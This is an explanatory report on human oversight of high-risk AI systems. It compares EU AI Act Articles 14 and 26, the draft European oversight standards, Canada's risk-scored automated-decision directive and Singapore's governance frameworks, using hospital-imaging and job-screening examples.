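# Human oversight requirements for AI systems: scaling them to risk and combining technical with organisational measures

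## What human oversight of AI means and who sets the requirements

Human oversight of AI is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to prevent or reduce harm. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires it for systems that could seriously damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act sets out this duty in a few paragraphs, and European standards bodies are still specifying how a software company or a hospital should carry it out. Their choices will determine much of what overseers have to work with.

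### A hospital tool and the people around it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people who work with an AI tool from the people who oversee it. Its example is a hospital tool that searches CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding), highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability score. A missed bleed can kill the patient, and a false alarm can lead to a needless intervention. The radiologists and emergency doctors who work with the tool look at its flags, read the images and decide on treatment. The people who oversee it are a senior radiologist, who audits those decisions and looks for faulty outputs, and clinical safety officers, who watch for drift, the slow loss of accuracy that can occur when patients or scanners stop resembling those in the tool's training data.

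These overseers have software that records diagnoses for later audit and flags possible misdiagnoses. This is a technical measure, meaning an oversight measure built into software or equipment. Other examples are alerts, explanations, logs and stop functions. The overseers also need time to review outputs, a channel between the front line and the senior radiologist, and a clear split of duties with the safety officers. These are organisational measures, which concern people and procedures and include training, staffing, authority, time and rules for escalating a problem. Gaube and colleagues classify the overseer's own knowledge, skill and motivation separately as human factors, though an employer influences these too, mostly through hiring and training.

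Under EU law, the provider is the company that develops the tool, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the hospital, which uses the tool in its own work. One organisation can be both. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it meets certain conditions in Article 25 of the AI Act, for instance by substantially modifying the system.

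An overseer is a person who has been given the job of human oversight. A radiologist who happens to notice an odd score is an overseer only if the hospital has given her that job. Gaube and colleagues likewise call oversight "deliberate". They also say it can take place over different spans of time. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient works in real time, whereas a system designer may follow the model over many scans and eventually retrain it, and a compliance officer may order that retraining after reading patient reports.

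### Risk, reliance and the loop

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. If the tool misses a bleed only once in ten thousand scans, the risk may still be large because the harm is so severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains after other safeguards are in place. The tool will still miss some bleeds after the provider has tested it, cleaned its training data and improved its accuracy, and human oversight exists largely to catch those. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe, which is a stricter test than whether someone was monitoring the tool.

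One account describes three ways human oversight can succeed, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection means spotting a bad output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy requires the overseer to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together outperform either one alone. An overseer who overrides too often introduces new errors.

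The opposite failing is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A doctor who sees a low bleeding score may examine the image less carefully than she would have without the score, which weakens the check meant to catch the tool's mistakes.

Policy writers often sort oversight by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" in which a system takes in data and produces an output. An expert group that advised the European Commission used three such labels in its 2019 ethics guidelines:

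- With a human in the loop, a person can step into every decision. A radiologist reads each scan before anyone acts on the score.
- With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. The tool might reorder the reading queue on its own, with a senior radiologist keeping an eye on the results.
- A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system at all. In a hospital that is as much a matter for management as for any doctor.

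A hospital can have all of these forms of oversight at once. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) matches the labels to levels of assessed risk, and its scheme is one of several that grade oversight. The labels alone indicate little about the quality of oversight, since a radiologist who has ten seconds to review each scan still counts as being in the loop. Article 14 of the AI Act, which contains the Act's main oversight requirement, uses none of these labels.

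### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. A system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, as recruitment and credit scoring do, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the product safety laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. Diagnostic software like the head-scan tool generally qualifies under the second condition, as a medical device.

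The law firm Arthur Cox concludes from draft guidelines the Commission published in 2026 that human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it cannot change what the system is for. A provider therefore cannot avoid the oversight duty by arguing that a person already oversees the system.

Article 14 has five paragraphs in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The first requires the provider to design and build the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and oversight, interprets this as requiring a person who can override the system, not just one who is present.

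Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the head-scan provider has to consider that a tired doctor might treat the score as a diagnosis. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These are residual risks, although the paragraph does not use that term.

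Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider may (a) build measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, (b) identify measures before sale for the deployer to implement, or do both.

Paragraph 3 divides measures by who implements them, so (a) and (b) do not correspond exactly to technical and organisational measures. The measures a provider builds into software under (a) are technical more or less by definition, but those it leaves to the deployer under (b) can be of either kind. The head-scan provider might tell the hospital to connect the tool's logs to its own audit software, which is technical, or to have a second doctor read doubtful scans, which is organisational. Some measures are hard to classify as either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which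 turns Article 14 into a list of questions for companies, gives mandatory human intervention steps as an example of a built-in measure. Such a step is software that enforces a procedure, and it achieves little if nobody has time to carry it out properly.

Paragraph 3 lets the provider choose "either one or both" types of measure, so it does not by itself require anyone to combine technical with organisational measures. The provider also identifies the measures in both cases, so a company that may have no experience of night shifts in the hospital decides what to recommend to the staff who work them.

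Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, above all where the system gives recommendations to a human decision-maker;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
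- (e) intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

For the head-scan tool, a safe state might mean that scans return to the order in which they arrived. Point (b) is the weakest of the five as drafted because it covers only awareness of the bias, and a person can be aware of a bias and still have it.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14 does not specify a number of overseers for any other use.

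### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to the provider's instructions. They must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months where they control them, and suspend use if they have reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act defines. Beyond that, deployers can decide how to organise their own resources to carry out the measures the provider has indicated.

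A provider that relied only on built-in measures would still be selling to a deployer with organisational duties. The Act combines built-in and organisational measures through two articles that bind different parties, but neither article includes a test of whether the measures work together.

Article 26 does not define "competence". For an AI tool used in radiology, it could mean competence in radiology, in how AI works, or in using that particular tool, so a hospital could try to defend assigning oversight to either a senior radiologist or a well-trained IT manager. The article does not define "support" either, and it mentions neither workload nor time. Amendments in 2026 softened a separate duty on general AI knowledge. Under the amended Article 4, providers and deployers must take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a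 particular level. The amendments did not change Article 26, so overseers of high-risk AI systems must still be competent.

### Standards, and the difference between a requirement and guidance

Standards help specify what open terms such as "effectively" and "necessary" require. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets agreed specifications for a product, process or service. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, it gives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, though they can rebut this with evidence. A provider may instead prove compliance another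 way, at its own effort and risk, but most companies prefer the presumption.

That gives a lot of influence to the committees that write the standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated by the Parliament's research service in October 2026, describes their slow progress. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrotechnical matters, for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management systems for AI providers, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development, so no standard on human oversight could yet give the presumption.

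Requirements are binding, and authorities can penalise those who breach them, whereas guidance explains or recommends. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describes itself as "not binding" and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the EU. The Commission still has to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. Those guidelines will have some indirect effect because the Act obliges member states to take them into account in their rules on penalties, but following them will not create a presumption of conformity. Completing a checklist like the one for recruitment does not create one either, and a company could answer every question well and still fail to comply with the law.

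Standards by convention use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company can ignore every recommendation and still claim that it follows the standard, so the choice between "shall" and "should" can matter more than the length of the chapter on oversight.

### When the duties begin

No provider or deployer yet has to comply with Article 14 or 26. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for those under Annex I. Shortly before the first date, EU legislators postponed both through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. They gave the late standards as one reason, and the late appointment of national authorities as another. The new dates are:

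| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two new dates.

A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as its design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A head-scan tool first sold in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years in a private clinic.

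The rules for medical devices may change again. Parliament and Council decided in the Omnibus talks to keep these devices within the full scope of the Act, according to an update in Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025, part of a wider revision of medical device law. It would exempt AI devices from the high-risk requirements and let the Commission introduce sector rules later. Parliament planned to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Even without that change, the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety law already protects people at least as well.

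According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, if anything settles whether the human backup behind an AI system is real before the high-risk rules apply, it is likely to be contracts. The delay also means there is no experience yet of compliance under the Act, so evidence on what good oversight requires has to come from elsewhere.

### Three claims about how to write the standards

The first claim is that standards should require more oversight for systems that pose more risk. Article 14(3) already makes this law, but that does not show that it works. Evidence that closer oversight fails to reduce harm in the riskiest uses would count against the claim, as would evidence that assessors cannot rate risk consistently enough to decide how much oversight to require.

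Another common view is that technical and organisational measures depend on each other, because an alert is of little use unless someone has the time and authority to act on it, and that person needs information to use their authority well. Studies in which one kind of measure alone reduced harm as much as both together would be evidence against this view.

The last claim is that providers and deployers need subject-matter experts to fit technical measures to the setting in which people will use them. These experts have professional knowledge of the task the AI system serves, as radiologists do for the head-scan tool. The claim would be weaker if teams without such experts produced alerts, explanations and stop functions that worked just as well in use.

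## How existing rules tie the amount of oversight to risk

Article 14 requires more oversight as risk increases, but it gives no method for rating the risk or for turning a rating into staff, time or approval steps. Canada and Singapore have each published a method, and a proposal from October 2025 offers another. These three methods can produce very different results for the same software.

An employer might buy a system that scores job applications and passes the top fifth to a recruiter, who picks people to interview. She can open the other applications, but nothing prompts her to. The amount of oversight this arrangement needs depends on whose rules the employer follows.

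### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and it applies even when an officer makes the final decision. The guide gives AI résumé screening as an example of a covered system. The directive would not apply to a private company using the same software.

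Before a department puts a system into use, it has to complete a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and publish the results. The current edition has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for up to 55 of those points, and impact on people and the environment for up to 52. The rest come from the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into.

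The level then determines what the department must do. These are the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Level | Score | Human involvement | Expert review | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None required | None | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | None required | At least one expert | Documentation | None |
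| III | 51–75% | Set points for intervention; a person makes the final decision | At least one expert | Documentation and courses | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Same as Level III | At least two experts | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check on completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The four levels create only two rules for human involvement. A system at 50 per cent or below may decide cases by itself, and one at 51 per cent or above may not.

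The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024) kept the division between the lower two and upper two levels but added duties to both. At the lower two levels, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At the upper two, they would also have to review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. At every level, departments would record human overrides and use those records to find faults. The Secretariat's page on the questionnaire, dated May 2026, still lists human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

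Oddly, the weights mean that even the gravest impact does not by itself require a person to make the final decision. If a department gave the gravest possible answer to every question about the decision and its impact, those answers would yield 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is Level II. The system would need about 26 more points for its data, its algorithm or the project around it to trigger the requirement, though most systems that serious would probably get them.

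Another 41 questions cover consultation and safeguards, such as audit trails and routes of appeal. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 points available for these questions deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. A system at 58 per cent then drops to 49 per cent, moving from Level III to Level II, where the 2023 table does not require a person to make the final decision. This deduction partly undermines the Secretariat's rule that carrying out the measures a level requires does not change the level. The rule is sensible because without it a department could adopt a safeguard, rescore the system and then drop the safeguard.

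From Level II upwards, qualified experts check the department's work. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they start with the questionnaire and check whether the evidence supports the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Level I systems don't need peer review, so a department that underrates its system as Level I also avoids the reviewers who might have caught the error.

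### How an AI interview scorer reached Level I

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* applies the questionnaire to Knockri, a commercial hiring tool that the Secretariat planned to try on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. Knockri transcribes candidates' recorded interview answers, looks for work-related behaviours in the text and scores each answer.

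Knockri received 33 risk points. Questions about data accounted for 16 of them, partly because an outside company collected the recordings. Five questions about effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment added one point each because the Secretariat answered "little to no impact" every time.

These figures fit an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for safeguards. On that scale, a risk score of 33 is 26 per cent, at the bottom of Level II. Knockri earned 37 points for safeguards, just above the 36.8 needed for the deduction. This lowered its risk score to 28, or 22 per cent, which is Level I. With one fewer safeguard point, Knockri would have stayed at Level II, where the 2023 directive requires an expert review and a public notice. Neither level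 requires human involvement in decisions.

Several of the answers are open to dispute. The Secretariat answered that the system would not use personal information as input, but the input consists of recordings of candidates speaking, which the same document later describes as personal information. It also answered that the system would make no assessments requiring judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the tool's purpose of rating interviews. And it rated the economic impact as little to none partly because the number of job openings stays the same however an employer selects people. That reasoning holds for applicants as a group, but not for an individual whom the system wrongly marks down. About five more risk points would have put Knockri at Level II even with the deduction.

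The Secretariat planned much more oversight than Level I requires. Human resources advisers were to review every candidate regardless of score, and human raters were to score a sample of interviews independently for comparison. Candidates could choose an in-person assessment instead. But these were choices made for a pilot, and the Level I requirements would not stop a later team from reviewing only the high scorers. The Government of Canada's separate guidance, *Artificial intelligence in the hiring process*, does hold hiring staff accountable for the final decision whichever tool they use. It also allows AI scoring only if staff can explain the tool's criteria and how they used the results.

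The screening system in the example resembles Knockri, but it filters applicants before anyone has met them, so a federal department might score it somewhat higher. Level I or II still seems more likely than Level III, which starts at about 86 points on the current questionnaire. Under the 2023 text, the department could then let the system reject four-fifths of applicants without human review.

### Singapore's grid and its framework for agents

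Singapore relies on voluntary guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework of 2020 has a grid that plots the probability of harm to the person affected against the severity of that harm. An organisation places its decision on the grid and chooses whether a person approves each decision, supervises the system and can take over, or is not involved. An online shop's product recommendations can run without human involvement because they are unlikely to cause harm and any harm would be minor.

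The grid comes closest of these schemes to the ordinary definition of risk. It has no points or cut-offs, so the employer with the screening system has a lot of freedom in choosing the level of oversight. Losing a chance at a job is a moderately severe harm, and its probability depends on how often the system misjudges people, which the employer may not know. A cautious employer would have the recruiter approve every rejection, while a less cautious one could defend having her supervise the system instead.

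In January 2026 Singapore introduced a framework for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, developed it. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as guidance that recommends both technical and non-technical measures, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* also calls it a best-practice guide.

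The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the factors an organisation should consider under this framework: how much error the field can tolerate, what sensitive data the agent can access, how far its actions extend and whether anyone can reverse them, how autonomous the agent is, and how complex the task is. The organisation should then define checkpoints at which the agent needs a person's approval, and keep the risk assessment up to date.

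These factors start to matter for the screening system once it also emails rejections and closes files. The employer then has good reason to require human review before the system sends a rejection. A recruiter can redo a ranking, but a rejected applicant who has since taken another job is hard to win back.

### The EU's list and the word "commensurate"

The EU ties oversight to risk in two stages. The first determines whether Article 14 applies at all, based on the list of uses in Annex III. Recruitment is on that list, so the screening system is high-risk regardless of its error rate or how many applications it sorts. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those performing a narrow procedural task, but never systems that profile people. Scoring applicants on their experience and skills will almost always count as profiling.

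At the second stage, the amount of oversight must be "commensurate", but Article 14 has no scale for deciding how much that is. The European Commission's summary of the article, which has no legal force, uses "proportional" instead and has no scale either. The provider has to judge how much oversight is enough, and an authority may later disagree.

The screening system's provider could start from what the overseer must be able to do, which includes reversing the output in a particular case. A recruiter who sees only the top fifth of applications will find it hard to reverse a rejection. The provider would probably have to make the rejected applications easy to reach, and might advise the employer to have the recruiter read a random sample of them. The term "commensurate" does not specify whether that sample should be one in ten or one in a hundred.

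According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. On that wording, a provider could still argue that a recruiter with real power to overturn the ranking is enough to take the system out. Arthur Cox reads the draft to mean that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. That reading rules out the provider's argument and fits better with a high-risk list based on uses.

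The Commission consulted on the draft guidelines until 23 June 2026, and they were still not final in September, when *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* described them as a draft. Providers therefore have an indication of the Commission's view but no final text. Canada avoids the problem because its directive also covers software that only assists an officer.

### A proposal that maps risk to oversight models

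The October 2025 proposal, *AI and Human Oversight*, could in principle supply the scale that the EU's second stage lacks. It has the organisation rate two things as low, medium or high. Model influence is the weight the AI output carries compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much damage a wrong decision could do, taking into account the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of catching the error first. A grid turns the two ratings into a risk level:

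| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-High | High |
| Medium influence | Low-Medium | Medium | Medium-High |
| Low influence | Low | Low-Medium | Medium |

The proposal contains no numbers, but its grid works like addition. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, each sum from 2 to 6 has its own risk level. The organisation then matches that level to one of three oversight models: a human in command for high risk, a human in the loop for medium to medium-high risk, and a human on the loop for low to medium risk.

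Adding the ratings can give very different systems the same oversight. A system that fully controls something trivial gets the same sum, and so the same "Medium" rating, as one that plays a small part in a decision that could kill someone.

The two lower bands also overlap if read literally, because both include "Medium". However, the proposal's example of a system that schedules patients' appointments uses "low to medium" for the single level that the grid calls Low-Medium. If the phrase means the same in the oversight rule, the bands don't overlap. A company applying the scheme would have to work out for itself which meaning applies.

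The two statements about loans are harder to reconcile. The general discussion says credit approval typically needs a human in the loop, while the worked example says a loan-approval system needs a human in command because it has high influence and high consequence. Part of the difficulty is that the oversight models can overlap rather than form a strict scale. The loan officer in the worked example is in the loop because he approves or overrides each recommendation, and in command because he can pause the system if he detects systematic bias.

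A more serious problem appears if the bank rates its system again after following the advice. Under a human in command, the proposal calls for the system to act strictly as decision support, which lowers its influence, perhaps from high to medium. The grid now gives Medium-High, which requires only a human in the loop. The bank relaxes its oversight, the system's influence rises, and the rating returns to High. The proposal encourages organisations to keep adjusting oversight as risk changes, but it does not specify whether they should rate influence before or after the oversight takes effect. Canada's rule that an organisation cannot lower a system's level by implementing that level's requirements is a better design, although the deduction creates a loophole in it.

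The proposal also doesn't settle how much oversight the screening system needs. The system's influence is high, since most applicants it scores badly go no further. The consequence could be medium or high, because the proposal has no rule for combining severity, probability and detectability. Wrongful rejections are very hard to detect, as the employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The worked examples rate poor career recommendations for students as a medium consequence and wrong loan decisions as a high one, and a job application resembles both. The employer therefore ends up with a human in the loop or a human in command, depending on which example it uses for comparison.

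### Why the job-screening results differ

| Scheme | Result for the screening system | Oversight that follows | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive (2023 text) | Probably Level I or II | No human involvement in decisions required | Federal departments |
| Singapore's 2020 grid | Moderate severity, uncertain probability | Approval of each decision or supervision, at the employer's choice | Nobody; voluntary |
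| Singapore's agent framework | Depends on what the system does beyond ranking | Approval at checkpoints, such as before rejections go out | Nobody; voluntary |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | A person able to override; amount "commensurate" | Providers and deployers, from 2 December 2027 |
| *AI and Human Oversight* | Medium-High or High | Human in the loop or in command | Nobody; a proposal |

The largest difference is between Canada and the EU. A Canadian department scores a project on many features and adds up the results, so a tool that screens job applicants can score low because its data is unclassified and its workings are easy to explain. Those features do not affect a tool's risk class under the AI Act. EU legislators decided in advance that recruitment is a sensitive use, whereas in Canada the department that wants the tool judges how much the tool matters to applicants.

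The schemes also grade different things. Canada's levels determine whether a person must make the decision, while Article 14 concerns whether a person could overturn it. Article 14 requires more of the software and may require less of the recruiter on an ordinary day. An employer could satisfy one scheme and fail the other. For example, a recruiter who signs off every rejection from a list of names and scores formally makes the final decision, but she may lack the information she needs to overturn any of them.

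### Objections to grading oversight by risk

Annex III sorts systems by category and does not measure their risk. It puts a CV sorter for a small bakery in the same class as one that filters applicants for a national employer, though the second can do far more damage. In its defence, the list is easy to apply and hard to dispute, and the requirement that oversight be "commensurate" still allows the bakery to do less. Scores do not strictly measure risk either. None of Knockri's 33 points reflects an error rate or an estimate of how often the system would harm a candidate. Annex III's greatest weakness is that a harmful use missing from the list gets no oversight under Article 14 until someone adds it.

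Scores are easier to manipulate than categories. Canadian departments rate projects they already want to run, and under the questionnaire's instructions, they should choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has not looked into its system's effects can therefore get a lower score than one that has. Knockri's margin of a fifth of a point shows that a single answer can change the outcome, though it does not prove bad faith.

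Canada publishes the answers to its risk questionnaire, so outsiders can recalculate the score and object. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, describes how the Secretariat has updated the criteria and scoring algorithm since the directive took effect in 2019. The questionnaire has grown from 51 risk questions to 65, and the 2025 revision added more detailed ones about systems, algorithms and impacts. But publication and revision do little to catch a system wrongly scored as Level I if no outsider examines it. Scoring unknown answers as high risk and sending a random sample of Level I assessments to expert reviewers would address the problem more directly.

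Rating severity correctly does not guarantee the right kind of oversight, which also depends on autonomy, speed and reversibility. Most of the schemes cover some of these factors. Article 14 mentions autonomy, Canada's questionnaire includes reversibility and duration, and Singapore's agent framework includes autonomy and reversibility. Speed gets less attention. *AI and Human Oversight* recommends that in self-driving cars a person should confirm safety-critical manoeuvres such as collision avoidance, or have strict authority over them, but a driver does not have time to approve an emergency stop. The risk rating is right, but the oversight has to take another form, such as limits set in advance on where and how fast the car may drive. The proposal acknowledges that human review can cause harmful delay in emergencies, but its grid does not account for this.

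The last objection is that low-tier systems can do a lot of harm in total. If a screening system wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred and a million people apply, it wrongly rejects ten thousand people, though no single decision looks grave. Another published Canadian assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise active claims, gave the system 30 points and placed it at Level I. A mistake there might delay only one claim, but the same mistake could recur across the whole workload. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has acknowledged this concern to some extent. Its *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the adequacy of measures for low-impact projects, along with scoring, among the issues for future reviews.

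At Level I, a department still has to test the system for bias, monitor outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions. The Secretariat also suggests more frequent reassessment where a system handles high volumes. The 2024 draft would have added quality assurance by people at this level. Checks of this sort suit the problem better than individual approvals would. A recruiter who approves rejections one at a time is unlikely to notice that the system marks down older applicants, but a colleague who compares a month of results by age group could see it quite easily.

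## What the draft European and international standards require

Article 14 has no scale for "commensurate" oversight, and the Commission has asked the European standards bodies to give providers something more definite. They have drafted prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final). The draft starts from the provider's own risk assessment and has clauses on reaction time and overload, neither of which Article 14 mentions. A companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

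### The Commission's request

In June 2025 the European Commission replaced its May 2023 standardisation request with one that matched the adopted Act. The new *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects for standards, of which human oversight is the fifth. Its two sentences of instructions specific to oversight require CEN and CENELEC to write specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14.

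The more substantive conditions apply to all ten subjects. Where applicable, a standard must include methods for testing compliance and "objectively verifiable criteria". It must also be proportionate and have an annex showing which clauses cover which requirements of the Act. The Commission accepts that a standard cannot deal with every intended purpose, so it asks for at least a range of technical options that a provider can assess and choose from.

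The request covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, which concern the AI system itself, the provider's quality management and the procedures for checking conformity. It does not cover Article 26. If a hospital buys a head-scan tool built to the finished standard, it therefore gains no presumption that its own overseers have enough training, authority or support.

The 2025 request no longer clearly obliges the standards bodies to write oversight measures for particular sectors, though they are still free to do so. Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, quote a sentence from the 2023 request that required, where justified, oversight measures specific to certain AI systems in view of their intended purpose. The 2025 instructions on oversight have no such sentence. The omission may be a drafting slip, because the 2025 section on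 accuracy has a similar sentence and the general part still refers readers to both sections for sector-specific rules.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, set out more detailed expectations in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). It says that a standard cannot prescribe the right oversight measures for every system, but should set clear requirements for how a provider selects, implements and tests them. The tests should establish whether the measures reduce risk, and should involve people where necessary. The JRC also wants standards to focus on risks to individuals, because existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses the AI. It adds that a document containing only guidance cannot provide a presumption of conformity.

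### How one draft became several

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the European standards. It first put logging, transparency and human oversight into a single text, prEN 18229-1. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, describes that text as high-level requirements with a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. By March 2026 the committee had begun to split the text, and ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. The version of Part 3 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the German standards body published on 7 August 2026, no longer covers transparency, only human oversight.

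The new scope statement does not include the method for adapting requirements to a domain, though the method may still appear elsewhere in the series. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a consultation page from the British standards body BSI, Part 3 offers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and "is not specific to any particular sector".

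Part 3 is still a draft. The latest recorded step is the public enquiry in Germany, which DIN says ran until 7 October 2026. Under CEN and CENELEC rules, their national members must still hold a formal vote and ratify the text. The Commission then assesses the text and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it for the work to finish.

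CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), still cites the combined text from before the split as its only normative reference, meaning a document whose content counts as part of the requirements. The committee will have to correct this reference before a provider can follow both standards together.

### Risk scenarios, reaction time and overload

DIN sells the full draft of prEN 18229-3 from €105.20 but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers. The draft contains both requirements ("shall") and guidance ("should"), and the headings don't show which of these a clause contains.

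Clause 5, on human oversight, takes up about half of the 29 pages. It states objectives and then covers risk management, which begins with identifying risk scenarios. For the head-scan tool, one scenario might be a small bleed that gets a low score at three in the morning, when only one doctor is on duty.

The next heading is "Reaction timeframe", which presumably means how quickly a person must act to prevent the harm. Risk grids tend to neglect this factor. The draft covers selecting and documenting measures only after this clause, so the provider would apparently consider reaction time before choosing measures.

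A separate clause covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as an emergency stop in a self-driving car. Article 14 does not state outright that such cases exist. If the clause is lenient about what can replace human intervention, a provider could avoid live oversight by designing a system too fast for anyone to follow.

The next heading is "Overload and conflict". Overload is an important addition to what Articles 14 and 26 cover. A hospital that gives one radiologist the alerts from six scanners has formally assigned oversight, but she may not be able to carry it out. "Conflict" is more ambiguous and could refer to overseers who disagree or to duties that compete for the same person's time. The last heading in this group, on reviewing oversight assignments, suggests that a provider should revisit its choice of overseers once the system is in use.

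### Three categories of oversight measure

The draft divides oversight measures into three categories:

- Retrospective review takes place after the system has produced its output. A senior radiologist might audit last month's scans.
- In alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in when the system or its monitoring software raises an alert.
- Continuous monitoring means that somebody watches the system while it runs.

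These categories sort measures by when a person pays attention, unlike the "loop" labels. Each has a weakness that a provider would have to weigh. A review next month cannot help a patient whose bleed the tool missed today, although it may reveal that the tool misses bleeds in one group of patients. An alert helps only if the software can detect its own failure, and a tool that gives a bleed a low score with high confidence will not raise one. Continuous monitoring covers more kinds of failure but takes far more of a person's time.

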